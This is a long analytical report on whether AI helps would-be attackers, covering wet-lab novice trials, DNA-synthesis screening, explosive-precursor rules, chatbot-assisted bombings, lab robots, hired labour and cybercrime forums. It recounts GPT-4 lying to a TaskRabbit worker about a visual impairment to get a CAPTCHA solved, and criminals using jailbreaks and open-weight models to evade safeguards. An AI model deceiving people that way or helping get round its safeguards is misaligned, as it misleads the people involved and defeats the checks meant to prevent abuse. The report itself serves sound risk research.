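The clearest sign of uplift was in growing cells. The difference in success rates between people with and without AI narrowly missed statistical significance (P = 0.059), but it was significant among those who attended at least 35 sessions (79.7% with AI, 62.5% without). People with AI also succeeded about six days sooner and needed fewer attempts.

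AI users got further even when they did not finish. Hong and colleagues divided the work into smaller steps and found that the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of the 22 steps they tracked, all except the final step of assembling DNA. Using a statistical model, they estimated an 81% to 96% probability that AI helped people advance, depending on the task.

Hong and colleagues also pooled the results of all five tasks to get a more precise estimate. For a typical task of this kind, AI multiplied the chance of success by an estimated 1.42, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. For the core sequence, the estimate was 1.32, with an interval from 0.69 to 2.35. Both intervals include 1, the value for no effect. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the measure they had registered in advance.

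Participants' difficulties only partly fit the tacit-knowledge account. The researchers had expected novices to find growing cells hard, because it depends on sterile technique and on judging the cells' health by eye, but more than half of those without AI managed it. Assembling DNA was much harder, partly because the AI models often supplied wrong sequences and recommended wrong ingredients. AI users requested their first materials sooner than the others but were no more likely to request the right ones. This supports Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's argument that novices cannot spot bad advice. But a model that gave better advice would remove much of that problem, even if novices' manual skills did not improve.

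Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. Hong and colleagues suggest that demonstrations convey some laboratory skills better than text. If so, a good video can pass on some tacit knowledge. Many participants also made limited use of the AI they had. About 40% never uploaded an image, although the models could comment on photographs. But heavier use did not predict success at growing cells, so more prompting alone might not have helped.

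### What nine completions can and cannot rule out

Only nine people in the trial completed the core tasks, so the comparison between the groups is very imprecise. The success rate with AI was 0.79 times the rate without it, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are compatible with AI having cut the success rate to about a quarter or having more than doubled it. (The upper limit matches that of the pooled estimate by coincidence.) If two more people with AI had finished, their group would have had the higher success rate.

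The trial was too small because the tasks proved harder than its designers expected. They had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. At the rate they observed without AI, a trial of this size had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling. The lack of a significant difference is therefore poor evidence that AI had no effect.

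The result does rule out the possibility that a quarter of novices like these could do the work in eight weeks with mid-2025 models. If the true rate had been 27%, the chance of four or fewer completions among 77 people would have been roughly one in a million.

The same few people seem to have succeeded at several tasks. Participants had to grow cells before they could try to produce the virus. If success at producing the virus and at assembling DNA had been unrelated, only about 2% of the group without AI and 3% of the group with it would have managed both. In fact, 6.6% and 5.2% completed the whole core sequence. Talent or persistence may therefore matter more than the average success rates suggest, and a real attacker might be unusually talented or persistent.

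The trial does not show that 6% of novices could build a dangerous virus, because the organisers supplied the laboratory and materials, simplified some tasks and chose a virus that is easier to make than influenza. Participants also did not have to combine the steps into one continuous project. In other respects the trial was harder than real life, because participants could not ask a person for help, study the subject between sessions or continue after eight weeks. Hong and colleagues warn against using their results as an estimate of the worst case.

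### What forecasters expected

The Forecasting Research Institute asked 30 people with strong forecasting records ("superforecasters"), 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists to predict the trial's results before anyone outside the trial knew them. Parry, Williams and colleagues report in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* that the median forecast was a success rate of 12% without AI and 27% with it. Superforecasters came closest, with 8% and 16%. Virologists were furthest off, with 30% and 40%, perhaps because people who have mastered a technique forget how hard it was to learn. The groups were small, though, and the differences between them were not statistically significant.

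The forecasters were more clearly wrong about how many people would succeed than about how much AI would help. Their median forecasts imply that AI would multiply the success rate by 2.25, which is within the trial's wide confidence interval. The virologists' two figures imply a ratio of 1.33, almost identical to the pooled estimate for the core tasks.

The result only slightly changed forecasters' opinions on the wider danger. They had put the chance of a very large human-caused outbreak in 2028, accidental or deliberate, at a median of 0.3%. Among the 65 who answered again after learning the result, the median fell to 0.2%, and nearly half did not change their estimate. When asked to imagine a repeat trial in which 25% of novices succeeded with AI and 5% without it, they gave a median of 0.7%. They thought even a fivefold increase in novices' success rate would only roughly double the risk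 of an outbreak, which suggests they expected other obstacles to remain.

### Other trials with novices and experts

An earlier pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory suggested that AI was more useful, but it had only ten participants. In *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025) asked employees with no laboratory experience to carry out a common three-day procedure with harmless bacteria. Five had only the internet, and the other five also had OpenAI's o1 model. Three of the five with AI succeeded at the first attempt, compared with one of the five without. Chance alone would produce a gap at least that large in AI's favour about a quarter of the time. After a second attempt, four of the AI users had succeeded, compared with two or three of the others (the paper gives conflicting figures). Experts helped anyone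 who got stuck, so the pilot does not show what novices can do without expert help.

The study's observations are more useful than its success rates. An earlier AI model that could process video and speech repeatedly gave volunteers instructions to press a red button on machines that had none. The o1 model mostly avoided this error, but its answers were so long that some volunteers found they slowed the work. Romero-Severson and colleagues recommend that future studies focus on how AI helps or hinders people at each step, since laboratory trials will usually be too small for firm statistics.

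AI helps novices far more when the whole task is on a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) reports the computer-based trial mentioned earlier, in which novices worked on eight sets of biosecurity-related problems, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). On three of the four sets that allowed a comparison, they also beat experts who had only the internet. The lower end of that 95% interval is just above the upper end of Active Site's pooled interval. Even allowing for the different tasks, the contrast suggests that much of the help AI gives on a computer does not carry over to laboratory work.

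Some of a model's ability is lost even before the physical work begins. In Zhang and colleagues' study, the models often did better alone than novices who used them. When a task is done on a computer, the simple remedy is to let the model do it, but in a laboratory this works only if a machine can also do the physical work.

Developers have also tested trained scientists, though on written plans rather than at the bench. In 2024, OpenAI tested GPT-4 with 100 people, half of them experts with doctorates and half students. According to *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, any uplift was mild and not statistically significant, though accuracy rose by 0.88 points on a ten-point scale for the experts and 0.25 for the students. In 2025, Anthropic reported that scientists with doctorates did 1.97 times as well at planning the reconstruction of a virus with Claude Opus 4.5 as without it.

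Anthropic's 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, the safety document published with the model, describes a trial with 33 biologists with doctorates. They scored an average of 0.64 out of 1 with AI and 0.37 with only the internet, a statistically significant difference. The assessors considered none of the plans fully workable. Anthropic's trials show that its recent models help people who already know a great deal, but do not show whether the better plans would lead to better results in a laboratory.

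### Is the skill barrier overrated?

In *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* (RAND, 2025), Brent and McKelvey argue that developers' safety tests wrongly assume that biological weapons require tacit knowledge. Their main comparison is with Anders Breivik, the Norwegian ultranationalist who set off a bomb in Oslo in 2011. He had no real scientific training and learned the necessary chemistry largely from the internet. His notes record how he chose between methods and solved a series of unexpected problems. According to *Tacit Knowledge and Biosecurity* (2026), a summary from the University of Virginia, Brent and McKelvey consider his work more complex than the laboratory techniques used with animal viruses. They conclude that persistence and good information can replace an apprenticeship.

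Brent and McKelvey argue partly from a definition, under which knowledge stops being tacit once somebody puts it into words. They therefore divide laboratory skill into separate abilities and ask whether AI can give spoken or written guidance on each. They judged that three models from 2024 gave them accurate guidance on recovering live poliovirus from synthetic DNA. The Belfer Center, a research institute at Harvard, similarly holds that language models can substitute for previously tacit knowledge.

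The Breivik case proves that a determined amateur can master difficult technical work, but it is little help in estimating how often that happens. Brent and McKelvey chose him because he succeeded, and nobody knows how many others tried and gave up. Danzig's comparison also weakens their argument, since he thought a recipe was much more useful in chemistry than in biology. Nobody followed the models' poliovirus instructions in a laboratory, and in Vogel's example, which involved the same virus, written instructions were not enough.

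The Active Site trial offers some support to both sides. Most novices failed even with AI, so accurate-sounding guidance was not enough for them. Yet five people completed the core tasks in at most 156 hours, with only the internet and no teacher. Breivik had much more time and a far stronger motive than a student paid by the hour, and an average over 77 students cannot refute a claim about one exceptionally determined person. Brent and McKelvey made their case without the trial's results, since they posted the first version two weeks before it began. The evidence so far is consistent with a barrier that stops most novices but not all. Vogel or Ben Ouagrham-Gormley would make a stronger claim about a complete weapon.

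### Trained people and the number of novices

Other critics think that novices are the wrong people to study. A trained biologist knows what to ask, can recognise a bad answer and may need help with only one unfamiliar technique. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* suggests that people with basic university training in biology may gain more from AI than complete novices do. Some past attackers had such training. Aum recruited scientists, and the FBI concluded that a senior US Army biodefence researcher had sent the anthrax letters of 2001. If AI helps people like these first, a trial with novices would show the danger only after it had risen.

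One argument for worrying about novices is that they far outnumber trained biologists. Suppose that one person in a million would commit mass murder with a biological weapon if they could. A country of 100 million people would contain 100 such people, but its 50,000 trained biologists would include only 0.05 on average. The two groups would pose the same total danger only if each trained attacker were 2,000 times as likely to succeed as each novice.

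A biologist who always completed Active Site's core tasks would be about 15 times as likely to succeed as the novices without AI. If an attack involved three separate stages of that difficulty, the biologist's advantage would grow to 15 × 15 × 15, or 3,375. The advantage therefore depends partly on how many difficult stages remain, as in Sandberg and Nelson's model. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley thinks existing studies are weakest on the later stages.

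Critics of the novice trials have found no public laboratory trial that measured AI's uplift for trained biologists. One reason is that experts are harder to recruit and differ more from one another. Researchers could account for these differences by giving each expert two matched tasks, one with AI and one without, and comparing that person's results. Luca Righetti, a senior author of the Active Site study, wrote for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, that researchers should start piloting trials with experts now. He expects trials in which expert teams work on something new to be the hardest, because success is difficult to define in advance.

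### The age of the models

The Active Site trial used models from mid-2025, which are now old. By Righetti's count, developers launched four new frontier models while the trial was running. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, published in September 2026, still relied on this trial for its conclusion that physical execution holds novices back.

Righetti proposes a new trial about every six months. The first cost $1.9 million, which he considers comparable to the cost of a leading biology benchmark. He sees skilled staff as the bigger obstacle, because the first trial took four people more than a year. Forecasters who knew the 2025 result expected slow change. Their median forecast was that 7% of novices using AI would complete the core tasks in a 2026 repeat, and 11% in 2030. These forecasts call for caution because AI's benchmark scores have risen faster than most forecasters expected,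 as Parry and colleagues note.

The trial suggests which difficulties are likely to shrink first. Wrong DNA sequences and wrong ingredients are errors of information, and Hong and colleagues say newer AI tools designed for biology already make considerably fewer of them. Novices are also becoming more practised at using AI. Poor technique may take longer to overcome, but the popularity of YouTube suggests that demonstrations help, and augmented-reality guidance could show beginners what to do as they work. Laboratory robots could do all the manual work for anyone with access to them.

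## Materials, equipment and hired hands

The novices in Active Site's trial did not have to buy anything, so no seller questioned their purpose. An attacker has to obtain materials and equipment, and may fail because they are scarce, expensive or reserved for licensed buyers. Trying to obtain them may also expose the attacker, because sellers can report a suspicious order and police can trace a completed one.

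A control on sales can block a purchase or help the police catch the buyer, but it doesn't always do both. A shop that sells to everybody but records each sale doesn't stop an attacker from buying, though its records may later help the police. If a shop refuses a sale and tells nobody, the buyer is free to try elsewhere. Suppose nine in ten suppliers would refuse a certain order, and a buyer approaches ten at random. The chance that at least one sells is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or 65%. If half of all refusals led the police to stop the buyer, that chance would fall to about 18%.

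### Explosive precursors

Explosive precursors are chemicals with ordinary uses, such as farming or cleaning, that can also go into a homemade bomb. Governments cannot simply ban these chemicals, so they control who buys them. Article 1 of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2019/1148* (2019) sets two aims, which match the two problems above: limiting the general public's access to these substances and making sure that sellers report suspicious transactions.

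Sellers must check who the customer is and whether the stated use is plausible, and report suspicions to a national contact point within 24 hours. Some countries let members of the public buy restricted chemicals under a licence. In France, local representatives of the state issue these licences, and sellers must keep their records for at least 18 months, according to RAND's *Cost–benefit analysis for synthetic nucleic acid screening in the European Union* (2026), which treats the precursor rules as a model for biology.

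The system depends on thousands of shops and websites noticing something odd. Evaluations of earlier versions of the rules found that many sellers did not know their duties, that enforcement varied between countries, and that online and cross-border sales were hard to control. Europalov's *Regelverk mot hjemmelaget sprengstoff (revisjonsforslag 2024)*, a Norwegian page that tracks EU law, records that the European Commission held a consultation between March and June 2025 on revising the current regulation, after its own evaluation found shortcomings.

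### Screening orders for synthetic DNA

Companies make DNA to order from sequences that customers send them. This step turns a design on a computer into physical material, and it has worried biosecurity specialists since at least 2006, when a journalist bought a fragment of smallpox DNA from a supplier that did not vet the purchase properly.

A supplier that screens its orders uses software to compare each ordered sequence with a database of sequences from dangerous pathogens and toxins, and staff review any match. The supplier also verifies the customer's identity and asks whether the order fits a plausible scientific purpose. Most orders pass without delay.

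On 5 November 2026, the United States adopted its strictest rules so far on buying synthetic DNA and RNA. Anyone who receives federal money for life-science research will have to buy these materials, and the benchtop machines that make them, from certified suppliers. According to NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, these suppliers must screen every order of 50 or more nucleotides (the letters of a sequence), verify customers, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years. A researcher who breaks the rules can lose funding immediately and be barred from receiving more for up to five years. The policy takes full effect in October 2027.

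The rules do not apply to privately funded buyers. *A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs* cites an estimate that a quarter of US research on human pathogens has no federal funding. That figure probably understates the problem, because someone planning an attack is unlikely to hold a federal grant. The policy will obstruct such a person only if suppliers screen all their customers. Suppliers that serve both kinds of buyer may well do this, but they are not required to, and a supplier with only private customers has little reason to pay for screening. Bills in both houses of Congress would close this gap.

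王 (2026), in *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*, cites reporting by the journal *Science* in which specialists welcome the policy but point out other limits. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University notes that it covers only new benchtop machines. These must refuse any job that a verified screener has not authorised, but the policy only encourages manufacturers to buy back or replace the many older machines already in laboratories. She adds that scientists can modify pathogens without ordering synthetic DNA. Drew Endy of Stanford doubts that the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which must test the screening systems, will get enough money to do so in time.

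Other countries rely more on voluntary screening. EU law does not yet require screening. In December 2025 the European Commission proposed a mandatory system, with fines of up to 5% of a company's global revenue. Mehta and Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, expect it to be adopted in 2027. The UK government published voluntary guidance in October 2024, and by August 2026 ministers were considering a legal duty, according to The Star's *UK plans safeguards to stop terrorists using AI for bioweapons* (2026). New Zealand's bill has stalled over unrelated provisions on genetic modification. China and India have no national screening policy, although the largest Chinese suppliers have joined an industry consortium whose members promise to screen. An international technical standard has existed since 2024, but *Compounding asymmetries in nucleic acid synthesis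 screening* notes that no country is obliged to adopt it.

Screening coverage looks very different when measured by number of suppliers than by share of sales. One map of the industry lists 1,000 suppliers across 81 countries. Of these suppliers, 69 are known to screen and 16 are known not to, while the practices of most of the others are unknown. Yet five companies that all belong to the consortium earn 45% to 50% of the world's revenue from gene synthesis. Share of sales is the better guide to how many ordinary orders are checked, but the number of suppliers that do not screen matters more for a determined attacker, who needs only one willing seller.

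RAND's study estimated that voluntary guidance would bring the EU net benefits of €193 million a year, tying screening to research grants €1.1 billion, and a law covering everyone €4.6 billion. One reason for the gap is that partial coverage achieves little when a refused buyer can go elsewhere. If a buyer approaches ten suppliers, raising the share that refuse from 50% to 90% cuts the buyer's chance of success from 99.9% to 65%. Raising it from 90% to 99% cuts the chance to about 10%. The ranking of the three policies is more reliable than the euro figures, which depend on assumptions about how often very rare disasters would happen.

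Reporting a suspicious order helps only if somebody acts on the report. The suppliers RAND interviewed had contacts in Britain and the United States for reporting worrying orders but knew of none in the EU, and they did not know what happened after a report. The new US policy should improve on this, since screeners will report flagged orders directly to federal authorities such as the FBI. The policy may also influence suppliers abroad. Mehta and Hopkins estimate that US rules covering the whole market could affect about half of global orders, because foreign suppliers would comply to keep American customers.

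AI companies want these controls too. FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026) reports that the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI joined DNA manufacturers in signing an open letter in favour of compulsory screening in June 2026. The AI companies have an interest in a safeguard that other companies would operate, but there is an independent argument for it. Righetti, Lukosiute and Black argue in *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* that physical checks become more important as AI agents make it easier to strip the safeguards from biological software. A supplier can still refuse to ship to someone whose agent has altered the software on their own computer.

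### Two bombers who consulted chatbots

Two bombings in the United States in 2025 show how an attacker can combine advice from a chatbot with materials that are easy to get. On 1 January, Matthew Livelsberger, a US Army special forces soldier, blew up a rented Tesla Cybertruck outside the Trump hotel in Las Vegas, having shot himself moments before. Police said he had asked ChatGPT about explosives, ammunition and whether fireworks were legal in Arizona. OpenAI said the chatbot had given him information already available on the internet and warned him against illegal activity.

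Livelsberger still had to rent the vehicle, buy fireworks and fuel, load them and drive to Las Vegas. He was the only person who died, and seven others had minor injuries. The truck's body contained much of the blast. It is unclear how much harm he intended, because in his notes he called the explosion a "wake-up call" and denied that it was a terrorist attack.

The attack in Palm Springs, California, on 17 May was much more powerful. Guy Bartkus, who believed that people should not have children, set off a car bomb outside a fertility clinic. The blast killed him and injured four other people. Federal prosecutors said that he had used an AI chat program to research explosives. They also charged Daniel Park with sending Bartkus about 180 pounds of a fertiliser chemical and paying for another 90 pounds. The two had experimented together in Bartkus's garage. The bomb badly damaged the building,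 but no patients were inside and the stored embryos survived.

Neither case shows how much the chatbot helped, since nobody knows what the men would have managed with a search engine. Livelsberger had military training, and Bartkus had a partner and time to experiment. The cases are better evidence about access to materials. Congress told the Department of Homeland Security in 2007 to regulate sales of the chemical that Park supplied. The department proposed a rule in 2011, but it was still not in force when Bartkus attacked. The shipments left records that prosecutors used against Park, but they exposed him as a buyer only after the bombing.

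### Automated and remote laboratories

Both bombers did the physical work themselves. In biology, where most novices fail at that work, a machine can now do some of it. *ABC-Bench* (Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI agents could program a liquid-handling robot, which moves measured amounts of liquid between small containers, to join pieces of DNA. In a simulation of the robot, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored full marks in all ten runs. Nine experts, working without AI for up to five hours each, averaged 0.20 out of 1. The experts made errors in both biology and programming.

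Liu and colleagues then tested an older OpenAI model, o4-mini-high, with a real robot. The robot assembled the DNA correctly in all three experiments. Most of Active Site's novices failed at a similar task, but the robot had the advantage of a commercial kit that included suitable ingredients and a ready-made piece of test DNA.

The robot also had a human assistant, who gave the model the kit's instructions, photographed the robot's work surface with a webcam, and told the model where the reagents were and how concentrated the DNA was. The assistant loaded the program, copied any error messages back to the model and ran the corrected version without changing it. Checking the result then required putting the DNA into bacteria and sending it to a sequencing company. The model wrote the program and the robot measured the liquids, but people still had to buy the materials, stock the robot and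 handle what it produced.

AI developers have also worked with much larger automated laboratories. In February 2026, OpenAI reported that GPT-5 had designed experiments for a laboratory run by Ginkgo Bioworks, which ran them and returned the results so the model could plan the next round. The laboratory tested more than 36,000 mixtures for making proteins outside living cells, and the best cut the cost of production by 40%. People still prepared the reagents and loaded the machines. Active Site's novices had to grow human cells, but neither this project nor Liu and colleagues' experiment required a robot to do so.

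A laboratory robot can be bought or used remotely, and the constraints differ greatly between the two. An owner has no outside operator to question an experiment. The AI model might refuse to help, but joining DNA is so routine that only one of the eight models Liu and colleagues tested ever refused. Owning a robot reduces the need for manual skill, but the owner still needs money, materials and maintenance.

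A remote laboratory saves the customer from buying equipment, but its operator sees what the customer wants to do. The operator can ask for proof of identity, have a biologist read the protocol, or turn the job down. The constraint therefore shifts from the customer's practical ability to the operator's judgement, and its strength depends on how carefully the operator checks. The new US policy imposes duties on grant recipients, DNA suppliers and makers of synthesisers, but it does not similarly require laboratories that run experiments for others to vet their customers. Righetti and colleagues want governments to oversee such laboratories as well as DNA orders. The need may grow quickly, since the UK government's *UK Biological Security Strategy implementation report* lists robotic laboratory platforms among the technologies now changing biology.

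### Robots and drones

Drones can spare attackers the danger of going to the target, but an attack may still need many people to prepare and carry it out. In June 2025, Ukraine's security service launched 117 small drones from trucks parked near Russian air bases, some of them thousands of kilometres from Ukraine, so no Ukrainian soldier had to enter a base. President Zelensky said that the operation had taken more than 18 months to prepare and that each drone had its own pilot. Other people had to smuggle in the parts, assemble the drones and hide them in the trucks, whose drivers reportedly did not know what they were carrying.

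A lone attacker would have much less to organise but could also do less, because a consumer drone can carry only a light load and fly for a short time. Some outside checks remain. US rules require most drones to broadcast their identity and location, which helps police find a pilot but does not stop a flight. DJI, the largest manufacturer, used to block its drones from taking off in many restricted areas. In January 2025 it replaced most of these blocks in the United States with warnings that the pilot can dismiss, arguing that responsibility lay with the operator.

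Robots that do varied manual work in ordinary buildings have been slower to arrive. When the company 1X began taking orders for a $20,000 household robot in October 2025, it planned for its staff to take control remotely when the robot could not do a chore. An employee who takes over can see the task, which acts as a check on the owner. Better software would make the employee unnecessary and remove that check, though the company could still choose to monitor its robots.

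### People hired for a single task

For most physical jobs outside a laboratory, the most capable substitute for an attacker is another person. Europol, the EU's police agency, uses "violence as a service" to describe criminals recruiting others online, often teenagers, to carry out threats, assaults and killings for money. In December 2025, Europol announced that a multinational task force it supports had made 193 arrests in its first six months. Those arrested included 63 people suspected of carrying out or planning violence, 84 recruiters, 40 people who had provided other help, and six who had ordered the attacks. The large number of recruiters suggests that hiring strangers takes a lot of work, though the figures also reflect whom the police chose to pursue.

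States use the same method for sabotage. Dylan Earl, a British drug dealer, took instructions over Telegram from an account linked to the Russian mercenary group Wagner. He arranged for other men to burn down a warehouse in east London used to send aid to Ukraine. The fire, in March 2024, caused about £1 million of damage, and a court sentenced Earl to 17 years in prison. His Russian contact could cause this damage without entering Britain, but had only loose control over the result. Messages shown at the trial included a complaint that the men had acted too soon.

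Earl's recruits knew that they were committing arson, but a recruit can also be deceived about the task. In 2017, two women wiped a nerve agent on the face of Kim Jong-nam, the half-brother of North Korea's leader, at Kuala Lumpur airport. They said they thought they were taking part in a prank for a television show. Malaysian prosecutors eventually dropped the murder charges against both, and one pleaded guilty to a lesser offence. The organisers recruited and rehearsed the women in person. Deception gave them people to carry out the attack, but it did not make it easier to get the nerve agent, which they had to supply themselves.

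AI could take over recruiting, instructing and paying hired hands. OpenAI's 2023 system card for GPT-4 describes an early demonstration. The model asked a worker on TaskRabbit, a website for hiring people to do odd jobs, to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep out software. When the worker asked whether it was a robot, GPT-4 replied that it had a visual impairment, and the worker solved the puzzle. The model had considerable help from the researchers running the test, from the organisation that later became METR.

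The practical obstacles have since shrunk. A website called RentAHuman opened in February 2026 to let AI agents find people and pay them for errands. Early reports described many more people offering their services than paid jobs, and some of the jobs were publicity for AI companies. An agent can hire somebody in principle, but it needs a worker in the right place who will accept the job, do it properly and prove it was done.

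The checks in this market mostly protect the person paying. TaskRabbit, for example, runs background checks on its workers, but clients do not have to explain the wider purpose of an errand. The worker may be the only person who sees enough to become suspicious, and will see less if the job is a small part of something larger. Criminal channels on messaging apps do not check the purpose of a job at all. An organiser who hires strangers does not need to be present, skilled or brave, but does need money and reliable recruits. AI can send offers to thousands of people at once, so it may reduce the recruiter's work long before it makes recruits more reliable.

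## Skill and labour in cybercrime

Many cybercriminals rely on software, hijacked computers and stolen passwords rented from other criminals, who may never learn how they were used. Long before ChatGPT appeared, this trade had greatly reduced the technical skill a newcomer needed, but it had done much less to reduce the daily labour of running a criminal business.

### An industry of rented services

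*Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?* (Hughes, Collier and Thomas, 2026) traces how cybercrime developed. In the 1980s, a few fairly skilled people built their own tools and experimented with breaking into networks. Larger communities formed in the 1990s, and beginners, known as "skids", ran programs they barely understood. The people who wrote these programs began to sell them, but the programs were hard to use, so a second market developed for helping buyers use them. Sellers eventually found it more profitable to run the tools themselves and charge for the results, which is known as cybercrime-as-a-service.

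Cybercriminals now specialise. One group breaks into company networks and sells the access, while another rents out a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. Workers with almost no technical skill carry out some of the steps. Collier and others found that many people in these jobs were bored, overworked and badly paid.

Hughes and colleagues argue that technical skill now matters only marginally to success in cybercrime, although hackers still admire it. Criminals rarely discover new kinds of attack, because they lack the money, equipment and expertise for research. Academics, security companies and governments make most of these discoveries. Criminals are better at adapting mature technology and finding ways to make money from it. Their main obstacle to growth is often the "boring" work of administration, customer management and cashing out (turning the proceeds into money they can safely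 spend).

People who can rent a working attack have little use for a chatbot that teaches them to write one. A criminal business could gain more from AI that answers customers' complaints and keeps servers running, though neither task resembles hacking.

### How a criminal technique grows

In *Silicon Den* (2021), Ross Anderson and colleagues compared cybercriminals to start-up founders. According to a summary by Hughes and colleagues, the paper divides the growth of a criminal technique into six stages. Junk websites can illustrate these stages. People fill the sites with cheap text and push them up Google's rankings to earn advertising money.

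1. Preconditions make the technique possible. Search engines send visitors to unknown sites, and advertisers pay for those visitors.
2. Newcomers overcome the barriers to entry, such as learning to build a site.
3. They compete to find a way to scale up, for example with ready-made templates.
4. Bottlenecks slow them down. Somebody has to write text good enough to rank.
5. Defenders are absent or frustrated, so the sites stay up.
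6. Saturation sets a hard limit. Too many sites compete for the same visitors, and the income from each one falls.

Much of the debate about AI and crime concerns the second stage. But people who get past a barrier to entry still face the later bottlenecks, and their arrival brings saturation closer. Removing a bottleneck can increase crime more than lowering a barrier to entry, because it lets established criminals expand.

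Few techniques get through all six stages. Criminal start-ups have no outside investors and no protection from predatory competitors, and police arrest some of their founders. Well-paid legitimate jobs also draw skilled people away from cybercrime. Hughes and colleagues therefore expect most experiments with AI to fail and the successful ones to take a long time to mature.

They describe two extremes that AI might produce. In the first, which they call "Stand-Alone Complex" after a Japanese animated series, one person can buy a "crime gang in a box" and leave it to run largely on its own. In the second, "vibercrime", coding assistants speed up routine work and may bring in more beginners, but the business of cybercrime stays much the same.

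### What criminals told one another about AI

To see which was closer to reality, the three researchers, from the universities of Cambridge, Edinburgh and Strathclyde, searched a Cambridge collection of more than 100 million posts from underground forums and chat channels for AI-related words. They found 97,895 threads started between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and December 2025. Many of these threads had little to do with AI, because the search words included "model" and "prompt".

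Two researchers read 3,203 of the threads closely, and one of them also read more than 20,000 others. They chose 600 of the 3,203 at random, and a language model identified the other 2,603 as discussions of "vibe coding", in which a person describes a program and lets AI write it. About four-fifths of the threads they read closely were therefore those most likely to contain stories of beginners succeeding with AI, which makes the evidence that such stories are scarce more convincing, at least for these forums.

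Until late 2024, sellers regularly advertised "Dark AI", chatbots supposedly built for crime. Hughes and colleagues found no significant evidence that these products helped beginners to learn or to build working tools. When the apparent developers of one product closed it, they admitted that it was only an unrestricted chatbot and that anyone could get equal or better results from ChatGPT. An earlier study by Lin and colleagues found that 212 such services relied on eight underlying services.

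Ordinary coding assistants were more useful, but mainly to people who could already program. The assistants replaced searches for error messages and saved time on generic tasks, often in users' legal jobs or hobby projects. Beginners could not tell which part of a program had broken or explain the fault to the AI. The novices in Active Site's laboratory had a similar problem with wrong ingredients. But unlike those novices, a beginner in cybercrime can instead use a ready-made script that works.

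Newcomers also visit the forums for company and status. One user complained that automated replies defeated the purpose of a place that people visit for human contact. An AI tutor can replace some of the teaching on a forum but not the friendships, which help draw people into crime and keep them in it.

Forum posts are imperfect evidence, because people judge their own productivity badly and a criminal with a profitable method may keep it secret. Hughes and colleagues reply that someone with a reliable method could also sell it or win admiration for it. Forum users did discuss AI at length where it helped them.

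The main successes were in schemes that make little money per victim or customer and so depend on volume, including junk websites, social media bots, some romance scams and mass-produced e-books. AI supplied cheap text and images and made automated accounts seem more human. Users still described doing a lot of editing and supervision, often for only a few hundred dollars a week.

These schemes also ran into saturated markets. From 2024, owners of junk websites complained that their income was falling as people turned to chatbots and Google's AI summaries. Many responded by using AI to produce even more pages. Some romance scammers said they were losing lonely potential victims to chatbots, and that those who remained had become more suspicious. A few scammers switched to having fewer, more personal conversations and charging more for them.

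Up to December 2025, forum users said almost nothing about using AI agents to run servers, manage botnets or cash out. On this evidence, AI had hardly begun to do the administrative work that limits growth.

### Safeguards as a cost to criminals

A criminal who wants forbidden help from a mainstream chatbot needs a jailbreak, a way to make the model ignore its safeguards. Forum users shared jailbreaks easily at first. By late 2024 they were complaining that jailbreaks were hard to find and usually worked for only a few days or a week. Some switched to open-weight models, where a jailbreak keeps working because nobody updates the downloaded copy, but they found these models slower, less capable and demanding to run.

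Hughes and colleagues conclude that safeguards work even though determined people get past them. Someone who needs one answer has to succeed only once, but a business that depends on the answers has to find a new method each time the old one fails, which makes it harder to build a stable operation on a large scale. They compare this to police action against services that rent out attacks on websites. Closing these services one at a time makes it harder to take part, even though it looks futile.

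Prices for fake nude images give a rough measure of what it costs to get around AI safeguards. In 2023, one seller charged a dollar for a single picture and $40 for 50. Customers would have had little reason to pay if mainstream tools had produced such images on request. Hughes and colleagues suggest tracking these prices to see how well safeguards are working. In early 2026, Grok, the image generator built into the social network X, let ordinary users make sexualised pictures of real people with no special effort, which shows how much abuse a modest obstacle had been preventing.

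Safeguards on the best model hinder a criminal only to the extent that it outperforms the best model available without them. The forum users' complaints about open-weight models mostly concerned the models of 2024 and 2025. By November 2026, Eric Loui, an analyst at the security company CrowdStrike, said that attackers did well with older open-weight models whose safeguards were easy to overcome, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026). Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported that attackers were using "cheap, capable open models" or buying access to commercial ones from illegal resellers. Safeguards had become a much smaller obstacle to this kind of hacking. They may still matter more for tasks that only the newest closed models can do.

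### Wide adoption with little profit

Hughes and colleagues later extended their study to 10 July 2026 and closely read another 575 threads. They found that cybercriminals had begun adopting Claude for coding on a large scale in January, at about the same time as the legitimate software industry. Most used it for the ordinary programming that any online business needs. Beginners still complained that they could not get useful results, and users increasingly reported AI-written projects whose faults had built up and were hard to repair.

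Users often announced that they had finished a program with AI, then complained that they could not make money from it. Prices for software work fell and freelance jobs became scarce. In one typical discussion of personal finances, people mentioned doing low-paid manual work to supplement their income from fraud. Hughes and colleagues describe AI coding as a new baseline rather than a quick way to get rich, though agents had begun to take over some dull maintenance.

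Competition is a likely reason for the lack of profit. If every seller can write software more cheaply, they undercut one another and customers keep most of the benefit. The lack of profit is therefore only weak evidence about harm, because cheap tools could help buyers attack more people even if the sellers earn little.

The three researchers' advice to governments and companies is "don't panic", but they worry that AI will put legitimate programmers out of work and push some of them into crime. That would give criminal groups more skilled workers even if AI taught no one to hack.

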